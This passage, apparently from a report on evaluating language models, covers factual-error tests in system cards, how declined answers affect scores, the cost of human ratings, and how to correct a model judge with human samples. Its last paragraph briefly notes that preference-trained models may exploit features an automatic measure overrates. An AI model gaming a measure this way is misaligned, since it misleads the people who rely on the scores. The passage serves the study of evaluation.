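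To test factual accuracy, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported an error by an earlier model. It measured how often its new model made any factual error and how often the model repeated the reported one. The new model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns in the card that the error rates are much higher than in normal use. Users can report only the errors they notice, so subjects where mistakes are hard to spot may be under-represented. The sample may also make a new model look better than it is, because it was built from earlier models' failures and contains few questions that only the new model would get wrong.

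Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 usefully reports declined answers alongside right and wrong ones. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. Reporting only the correct answers would have shown an improvement. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's card, quotes 12.1% wrong answers and 55.2% "unsure" ones on a multilingual test, so the low error rate evidently owed a lot to caution.

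The same Anthropic card gives less detail about who does the judging. Its section on crowd workers lists preference selection and safety evaluation among their jobs, but does not specify whether different people do each. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers contributed to its assessment of the most serious risks.

Claims about preference can be much vaguer. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic writes that testers found the models communicated more clearly than earlier ones, but gives no win rate, number of testers or explanation of how they were chosen. These documents also compare new models mainly with older releases rather than with a supervised baseline.

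### When money is short

People's time is the main expense. At WebGPT's rate of about ten minutes per comparison, the 500 comparisons in the example would take 83 hours. Judging both models' answers to the 115 questions they both failed would take under 12 hours, at three minutes per answer. Detecting a 1-point change in accuracy would mean checking 23,600 answers by hand. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 3,900 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. With an answer key, a program could check them for little more than the cost of running the models.

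Tuning the baseline should come first, because collecting more ratings can't fix a comparison with the wrong baseline. Tuning requires computation but no labelling. The next step is to measure accuracy on questions with known answers and save the result for each question, which makes a paired analysis possible. Counting response lengths and refusals takes almost no extra work.

The rest of the budget should go to judgements that a program can't make, especially whether people with the source in front of them accept wrong answers. Rating new prompts is usually more useful than rating old ones again. A developer who can collect 600 ratings could have 450 prompts rated once and another 50 rated three times, which is enough for a rough measure of agreement between raters.

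Evaluators can also save effort by concentrating on items where the models differ, as *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* mentions. In the worked example, 425 of the 500 questions contributed nothing to the difference in accuracy. An automatic check could pick out likely disagreements for people to examine. Evaluators still need to check some of the other questions, and they must weight the final figures to restore the original mix.

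A model judge can also cover many responses while people check a random sample. Suppose the judge marks 74% of all a model's answers correct. On a sample of 300, it accepts 75% and careful human checkers accept 71%. Subtracting this 4-point gap from 74% gives a corrected estimate of 70%. If the judge and the checkers disagree on 10% of the sample, the correction alone has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so this method can't establish a 1-point gain. Each model also needs its own sample, because the judge may overrate one model's answers more than another's.

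*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) makes a case for using automatic measures when the budget is small. Even unbiased human judgements vary so much that a small sample may rank two similar systems wrongly, while an automatic measure can score thousands of outputs. This argument is weaker for models trained on preferences, because they may have learned to exploit features that the measure overrates. A few hundred careful human checks are too few to confirm a one-point difference between systems, but they can reveal a large error that the automatic measure makes across thousands of outputs.
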